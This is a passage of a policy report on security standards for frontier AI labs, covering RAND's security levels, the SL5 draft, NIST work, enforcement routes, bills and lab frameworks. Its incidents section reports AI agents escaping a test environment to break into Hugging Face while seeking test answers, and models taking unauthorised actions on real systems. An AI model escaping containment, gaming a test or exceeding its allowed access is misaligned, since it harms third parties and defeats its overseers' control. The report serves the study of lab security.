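The study cites a 2019 government review as evidence that industries write weaker rules. The review found that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover recognised best practice. But a federal commission had approved those standards, so government involvement had not closed the gaps. The study also gives a good argument for industry leadership, which is that engineers who know the systems may find cheaper, more effective measures, and labs may follow their own rules more willingly.

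The rating doesn't fully apply to a nonprofit. The SL5 Task Force doesn't depend on membership fees from labs, so it can write a stricter standard than they would choose for themselves. But it would get no better compliance than a consortium, and perhaps worse, since consortium members at least agree to follow the consortium's decisions.

### Enforcement without a regulator

Mitch and colleagues also argue that even the industry-run regimes for electricity and payment cards depend on government-granted powers that the AI industry lacks. This is true of electricity, where the industry's standards body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), could not penalise companies until Congress gave it that power in 2005.

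The claim is much weaker for payment cards. RAND's comparison lists no statute behind the card security standard, and the study notes elsewhere that the industry developed it independently of government. Card networks such as Visa enforce the standard through their contracts with banks, which in turn have contracts with shops. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can charge the shop's bank, which can pass the charge on to the shop. A shop that doesn't fix the problem may lose the ability to take cards. Courts enforce these contracts like any others, and Nevada wrote the standard into state law in 2009, but the networks didn't need a regulator to start charging penalties.

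A similar arrangement for AI would need a company that labs can't do without and that loses money when a lab is careless. Card networks and banks met both conditions, the second because fraud cost them money. Chip makers and cloud companies meet the first, since labs can't train models without chips. But they would lose sales by refusing a customer, several of them have invested in labs, and they would bear little of the harm if a foreign state misused a stolen model. Private enforcement is therefore possible in principle, but no company has a strong enough reason to pay for it.

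### From a draft to an obligation

A voluntary standard can become binding by several routes, and a standard may need more than one of them.

| Route | Who would enforce it | What a lab would lose by refusing | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST adopts the ideas | Nobody, until another route picks them up | Very little | SP 800-53 |
| Government purchasing | Agencies, through their contracts | Government work | Security rules for defence contractors |
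| Statute | A regulator or a court | Money, or permission to operate | Electricity standards |
| Insurance | Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | Multifactor login as a condition of cyber insurance |
| Private contract | Customers or suppliers | The deal | Payment cards |

**Purchasing** has the clearest record of making a voluntary standard binding. In 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, which adapted its general catalogue into requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A Defense Department contract clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement them. After the disappointing audit of 2019, the department designed a system of outside assessments, and its phased rollout began in November 2025. The requirements therefore became binding about two and a half years after publication, and systematic outside checks began after ten years. At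 the same pace, the SL5 draft of March 2026 would bind contractors in late 2028, about when the task force wants SL5 to be achievable, but outside assessments would not begin until 2036.

Contracts can carry heavy penalties even without a regulator. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about its compliance can owe three times what the government lost. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity.

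Other NIST documents have become obligations in the same way. Some federal purchases require compliance with SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chains, according to the law firm Wiley. The firm advises companies to comment on new drafts while they can still influence them. Private customers can also write security requirements into contracts. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw a need for stronger terms on when AI vendors must report incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But a bank buying from an AI lab would probably negotiate harder over its own data than over the lab's model weights.

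**Insurance** is better suited to enforcing SL3 than SL5. Insurers already ask about ordinary precautions against criminals, and have enough claims data to judge which ones work. They have no comparable record of state attacks on AI labs. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurers that don't cover such attacks have little reason to require labs to prepare for them.

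State law can also make a voluntary standard binding. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights and take account of national and industry standards. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A lab that promised SL3 in its framework would therefore be legally committed to it. It could avoid that risk by promising something vaguer, so the law may encourage labs to promise less.

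Officials can also make a request hard to refuse without changing any rule. The June executive order expressly excludes mandatory licensing (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*), but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the unpublished framework that followed a de facto licensing system. An official could privately ask a lab to meet SL3 before its next release, and after what happened to Anthropic, few labs would treat that as optional. This would be the fastest route, but the public would not know what the government had asked for, and the lab would have difficulty challenging the request.

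### NIST's July workshop and its draft

The SL5 Task Force has been trying the NIST route. On 22 July, a NIST workshop included a session on standards for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). Lisa Thiergart and RAND's Jair Aguirre presented SL5 and SL3, then Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI spoke about a framework for a data centre security standard, and Yang Guo of NIST described an analysis of the computing environment inside these sites.

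Guo and Tomlinson wrote SP 800-239, a draft that NIST published on 27 July, four days after the workshop ended. It is the government's first step towards standards for high-security AI data centres. Of its 50 references, six are to Wikipedia and none are to RAND or the SL5 Task Force. SP 800-239 concludes that established standards and guidelines for AI data centre security are lacking.

The authors must have known about the other work, since they spoke in the same session. Timing partly explains the omission, because they had probably finished the text before the workshop and RAND didn't publish its SL3 framework until August. But the SL5 draft had been public since March, and RAND's original security levels since 2024.

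The scope of NIST's draft better explains why it doesn't cite the SL5 draft. NIST's draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that run, store and give access to AI work. It leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and supply chains to a related initiative, and much of the SL5 draft deals with those subjects. The two documents still overlap on chips and networks, so NIST could have cited the SL5 draft there.

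NIST's history with supercomputers probably matters most. The draft is based on a comparison between AI data centres and the high-performance computers that scientists use, for which NIST already has an overlay. Three discussion leaders at the workshop, from Amazon's cloud business, a Defense Department computing programme and the University of Florida, had co-written NIST's earlier guidance on those machines. NIST would naturally extend a document its own contributors knew rather than the overlay the SL5 team brought, which was written for a much more dangerous attacker.

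The two drafts agree on several measures. NIST recommends a hardware root of trust, confidential computing and human approval for critical actions, and the SL5 draft has close equivalents for all three. They differ most on training across several sites. NIST lists the connections between data centres as a threat, since attackers could intercept the traffic, but proposes no specific remedy. The SL5 draft forbids direct links between the enclaves that hold model weights. The NIST draft is an analysis that private organisations may use voluntarily, and it has no numbered controls for an auditor to check.

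The draft doesn't cite the SL5 work, so the task force can't point to the draft as evidence of influence, though officials may have used ideas from the work without crediting it. The related initiative will be a better test, since it should cover the task force's work on buildings and staff vetting. Tomlinson chaired the session where Luis Cosio presented AI705, the proposed rules for secure buildings.

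The public had until 25 September to comment on the draft. In late August, NIST's published history still listed only the July version. It is unclear whether anyone asked NIST to add RAND or SL5, or whether a later version will add them. All comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so an outsider could find out what people asked for.

NIST can publish a voluntary document quickly. In October, five months after its workshop on AI incidents, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since the three agencies could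 agree on how to handle misbehaving agents, they could probably also publish joint guidance on protecting model weights.

### Defence purchasing and the bills in Congress

Defence purchasing law has gone furthest towards binding rules. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, directed the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The law covers model weights as well as finished software. The department is supposed to build on existing frameworks and put the requirements into contracts. It was due to update Congress by mid-June 2026, but its progress is unclear.

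This is probably the best opportunity for RAND and the SL5 Task Force, since both have already written their controls in the language of NIST's catalogue. But a purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell to the buyer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, so the rule might have little effect on one of the labs whose models are most valuable to steal. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a wider version that would make security vetting a condition of government contracts for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier models, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

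Congress has many AI safety bills before it but hasn't yet set a general security level for labs. The most relevant here, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess labs, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

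Under the same bill, unauthorised access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the deadline for reporting such incidents at 72 hours. It also describes a yearly review in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, would check whether the assessors remain independent of the labs.

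The bill would not directly require labs to adopt SL3 or SL5. But licensed assessors would need criteria to assess labs against, and the RAND and SL5 documents are among the few detailed enough to use.

Several other proposals bear on lab security:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers tell the Commerce Department about stolen weights within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
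- A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the GAO audit the measures that protect model weights. It would also renew the 2015 law on sharing threat information, which Congress had extended in February only until the end of September.
- Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
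- A Senate bill summarised in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give CAISI a basis in law but keep its standards voluntary.

Lawmakers introduced more bills in the autumn. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports one from three Senate Democrats on AI risk management and security. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, mentions an American AI Security Act with mandatory requirements, but this is a short news item and so weak evidence of what the bill contains.

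None of this was close to becoming law in September. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, had split a 269-page draft into separate bills so that the whole draft would not have to pass through as many as eight committees. Eleven of the bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The most opposed part of the draft would override some state AI laws for three years. Federal rules would replace frontier safety laws such as California's, so a lab could lose its legal duty to follow its own framework before the federal assessors had started work.

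### Do voluntary standards speed up regulation or delay it?

Electricity is the best example for both sides. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, power companies set up NERC to write voluntary standards. Some companies didn't follow them fully, and NERC itself asked Congress for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. By then, the industry had been writing standards for decades, so the government didn't have to start from nothing.

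But the penalties came forty years after the first failure, and after a second great blackout. The voluntary scheme may have made it easier for Congress to wait. Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted sooner without it, or whether a law passed in 1970 would have been any good.

Critics of the AI industry fear a similar delay. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, in a letter published by ARI (2026), asking Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. The signatories accept that voluntary transparency has brought some progress, but argue that the companies decide how far it goes.

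The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, announced the Frontier Security Institute, one of the new intermediaries between labs and government. People in the same small network evidently think intermediaries and binding rules are compatible.

The risk of delay depends on who writes the standard and how hard it is to meet. SL5 calls for chips and buildings that labs don't yet have, so they can't easily use it to argue that regulation is unnecessary. SL3 is easier to misuse this way. A lab could meet it in a year, advertise that, and tell Congress that the problem was under control, even though a capable state could probably still steal its models. RAND could make this harder by stating on every SL3 checklist which attackers SL3 isn't meant to stop.

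### Who should set the rules?

A security standard for AI labs involves more than engineering. The SL5 vetting scheme would affect who may work on the most advanced models, how closely employers may monitor staff and how easily foreign citizens could get these jobs. Expensive requirements would also favour the richest labs. Voters did not elect the people who wrote the scheme, and most have never heard of them.

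*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would give NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. Independent examiners would then work inside the AI labs. The proposal is modelled partly on the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. But the CDC manual that sets out those levels is advisory. Experts wrote it, and laboratories follow it largely because funders and the federal rules on dangerous pathogens refer to it. It is therefore a better precedent for turning expert guidance into an obligation than for having a regulator write all the rules.

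Handing the task to government also creates risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Washington to prepare for AI that automates its own research, but to avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects more state control and thinks the security risks are real, but warns that blind trust could leave frontier AI under the control of the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The secrecy around the White House framework makes both warnings more persuasive.

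Government standards also need outside checks. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement and proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), such as one run by MITRE, assess the models while officials with security clearances keep the final decision. These centres take no money from labs, so they have no financial reason to please them. But they depend on the agencies whose judgements they would check, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

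It would make sense for elected officials to decide which attackers labs must be able to stop, because that means weighing national security against cost, privacy and the pace of research. Working out how to stop those attackers would then fall to experts, because it requires an understanding of chips and espionage. RAND's levels make this division fairly easy, because Congress could require SL3 for some labs and SL4 for others without writing the controls itself.

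Electricity regulation already works roughly like this. NERC drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve them, send them back or order new ones. The courts may require a similar arrangement for AI. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private horse-racing authority write national rules, because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power to change them. Congress responded within weeks by giving the commission that power. If Congress gave the SL5 standard legal force, it would probably have to let a public body rewrite the standard, and the task force would have to accept that officials might weaken some requirements.

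## Whether AI labs follow the standards

Until a law or contract makes them binding, RAND's security levels make a difference only if labs choose to act on them. Discussions of whether labs "follow" a standard often run together four separate claims:

- The lab cites the standard in its policies.
- The lab promises to meet it.
- The lab actually meets it, whether or not it ever promised to.
- An outsider has examined the lab's defences and confirmed that it does.

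At least two of the largest labs cite RAND's security levels, but neither has made an unconditional public promise to reach SL4, and no outside audit against the levels appears to be public.

### What the labs' safety frameworks name

Frontier AI labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Of the versions compared here, only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's use RAND's scale.

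| Lab and version | RAND level it names | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | SL4, for two kinds of very capable model | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do | Recommendation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None; it has its own "High" and "Critical" standards | Commitment, with OpenAI judging whether its controls are enough |
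| Microsoft, February 2025 | None; it describes the attackers it expects to stop | Commitment for high-risk models, with the strictest measures still to be worked out |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | Commitment, limited to what is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | None; it describes a motivated attacker without a state's backing | Statement that it already has this protection |

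Labs revise these documents often, so some of the 2025 wording may be out of date. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. Mitch and colleagues predicted that self-regulation would leave security standards uneven across the industry, and the variety among these documents fits that prediction.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or double its pace. It says a developer with such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit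 to following alone. Its own plan for models that automate research is to complete ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and to log and analyse all critical development work.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safety and security measures were in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

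When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible, as Blockchain News reported. Nevo and colleagues had instead concluded from the difficulty of the problem that labs should start investing immediately. A lab can therefore cite a standard that nobody can meet yet as a respectable reason to promise less.

The blogger Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new policy is a commitment. This is a fair description of the SL4 wording, but it goes a little too far for the policy as a whole, because Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its existing protections and publish regular risk reports.

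In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on expected progress rather than on what its current models had done. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its safety policy. By Anthropic's reckoning, then, the industry now needs roughly SL4, but the company does not appear to have said whether it has reached that level.

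Anthropic promised to delay development if it had a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, and no strong argument that the risk was contained. The second condition probably isn't met, since the leading US labs are often only a few months apart.

### A dispute nobody outside could settle

Anthropic's existing protections follow its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is easy to mistake for RAND's SL3 but covers different attackers. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 covers in May 2025, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, it activated the standard for a new model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

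In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably not meeting even the ASL-3 standard. Model weights sit in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they are only as safe as those companies make them. He pointed out that the standard covered "corporate espionage teams", and that an executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines. He put the chance of an attempt within a year at about 6%, but a promise to withstand a type of attacker should hold however unlikely the attack is.

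Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in every environment, including the cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, said that people at a partner company could count as insiders, which would put some of them outside the standard. Habryka estimated that this reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 that most readers would assume. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but could not explain why the policy referred to access to *systems* instead.

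Habryka had the stronger argument about wording, since few readers would take "insider" to include another company's executives. The argument about security was not resolved, because Anthropic could not give the details without helping attackers and Habryka could not test the defences. Habryka accepted that this was a real difficulty but remained sceptical. An outside assessor with access could have answered the question about security, but someone would still have had to decide what the promise meant.

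### What outsiders have checked

Several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have passed commercial security audits, such as those for ISO/IEC 27001. The auditors check that a company has a sensible process for finding and managing its risks. They don't try to steal a model the way a foreign intelligence service would, so a certificate is weak evidence that a lab meets SL4 or SL5.

Public ratings of labs cover more topics in less depth. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risks, published grades from a panel of independent experts. The panel judged seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The grades covered topics such as risk assessment and governance. Nobody tested the companies' networks, so a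 lab that kept excellent defences secret could get a low grade.

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, neither of which is a security audit. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not how good the results were. Outside experts must also review a risk report that omits important information if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic requires these experts to know about testing models for dangerous abilities, but doesn't specifically require experience of breaking into data centres. In the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about misaligned models, the section on model weight security is less than a page long.

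The evaluators now working inside labs mostly study what models do and how fast research is moving. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the evaluators Anthropic has brought in. Accenture has a large security business, so it could examine defences against theft, but it is unclear whether that is its job.

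Otherwise, labs assess their own progress. Anthropic says it has launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. In October, it marked another goal complete nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), but that goal concerned finding ways around a model's safeguards against misuse rather than preventing theft. Publishing goals in advance makes it harder for a lab to abandon them unnoticed, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the lab's security would stop a thief.

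### The security incidents of 2026

Labs' accounts of their own failures are the best public evidence of how their defences work in practice. The failures of 2026 mostly involved the labs' own AI models, and none appeared to involve foreign spies.

The most serious was at OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards in order to measure those skills. A technical report by OpenAI gives most of the dates:

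| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over a supporting system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
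| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI had made the connection. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

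The agents first reached the internet twelve days before OpenAI made the connection. This delay supports one of the more burdensome ideas in the SL5 draft, a physical cap on outgoing data, which is supposed to work even if nobody notices a theft. In twelve days, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte model about 130 times at 1 gigabit per second, but only about 13% of it at 1 megabit per second.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In three cases, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from Irregular's misconfigured test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model that was meant to have internet access took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called these events partly a "failure of operational security" and said the company had largely relied on one layer of defence when it needed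 several.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the three cases, because they happened on someone else's systems. This is true but incomplete, because the company had let its models run on those systems with reduced safeguards. It has since asked every organisation that tests unreleased models in this way to follow a set of security practices, including checking before each test that the environment is closed.

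In April 2026, a tip from outside Anthropic also led it to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used its models for work they were not assigned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route they used stayed open for several weeks and gave access to one of Anthropic's most capable models for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights.

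These incidents don't show that RAND's levels or the SL5 standard fail, because neither company claimed that the environments involved met them. RAND wrote its levels mainly to protect the places where weights are kept, and a test environment may be somewhere else. The lack of any reported theft of weights in these cases doesn't show that the weights are safe, since the most skilled thieves would try to leave no trace. Counting incidents is a poor way to compare labs, because a lab that monitors and publishes more will look worse.

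The incidents are more useful for testing assumptions. OpenAI concluded that it needed several overlapping, independent controls, and Anthropic reached much the same conclusion. RAND already calls for this from SL3 upwards. The SL5 draft requires a network with no outside connection, which would have cut off the agents' route to the internet but would not have corrected the decision in June to let the test continue.

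### Would the labs have improved anyway?

Labs have done more about security in 2026. Anthropic began a company-wide effort in early April. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls and accepted slower research as a result (OpenAI, 2026).

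In November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The number of fixes is hard to interpret because a large number could mean a thorough search or poor initial security.

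The SL5 draft may not have prompted Anthropic's April effort, although it appeared just before, in March, and several of Anthropic's changes resemble its requirements. Anthropic said it acted because its Mythos model was now good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more AI agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. A lab with those problems would probably have restricted access to its weights even without an SL5 standard.

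One argument that intermediaries changed practice is that labs now use their terms to describe security. Before RAND published its security levels, a lab could say its security was "strong" without saying against whom. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now name a level, so critics can ask whether they have reached it. Security staff from the labs have also spent time on the SL5 Task Force, which suggests they find it useful. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that one lab's security chief encouraged it to keep pushing for higher standards.

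RAND recommended bandwidth limits in 2024. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it had limited the bandwidth available for data leaving the systems that held its weights. Microsoft's 2025 framework mentions physical bandwidth limits as a likely future requirement. These limits are better evidence of RAND's influence than most measures, because few companies have a reason to slow down their own connections, whereas any company might adopt multifactor login.

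But even this idea has several possible sources. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed limits on uploads in February 2024, a few months before RAND's report. RAND also thanked Clinton, who then led security at Anthropic, so the labs may have influenced RAND as well as the reverse. Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024, including a requirement that several people approve access to weights and the use of decoy copies to catch thieves. It noted that many of its measures were already in place.

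The argument that intermediaries changed little is that labs had their own ideas and reasons to act. In early May 2024, weeks before RAND's report, OpenAI published six measures for protecting advanced AI, including chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were needed. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi credits that policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own and with shaping later state laws.

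Labs also copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account because it credits Anthropic with improving other labs' behaviour. It is still plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers.

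No lab appears to have publicly promised to adopt the SL5 standard, which is the most damaging fact for the intermediaries. The institute's evidence of influence is also weaker than it first appears. It says its work inspired an Anthropic "Transparency Hub tracker", but that work came from a different programme, on AI risks in general, and a web page about safety practices doesn't protect any weights. The security chief who praised the task force is anonymous, so nobody can ask that lab what it did differently afterwards.

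Secrecy makes both cases hard to prove. A lab that had adopted half the SL5 draft might not disclose it, to avoid revealing to attackers which defences it had. The people who ran the workshops may know of such changes but be unable to discuss them. Based on the public evidence, the intermediaries have probably changed how labs describe and plan their security, and may have led labs to adopt some defences sooner, but outsiders can't tell how large these effects are.

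Chip and building contracts could provide better evidence. The SL5 draft says labs should require features that most buyers don't need, such as shielded racks and chips that stay secure even if their host computers are compromised. If these features were rare in orders signed before March 2026 but common in later ones, the standard would be a likely cause, especially if the contracts cited it. A lab could let an outsider compare old and new orders in confidence and publish only which SL5 features it had started to buy.
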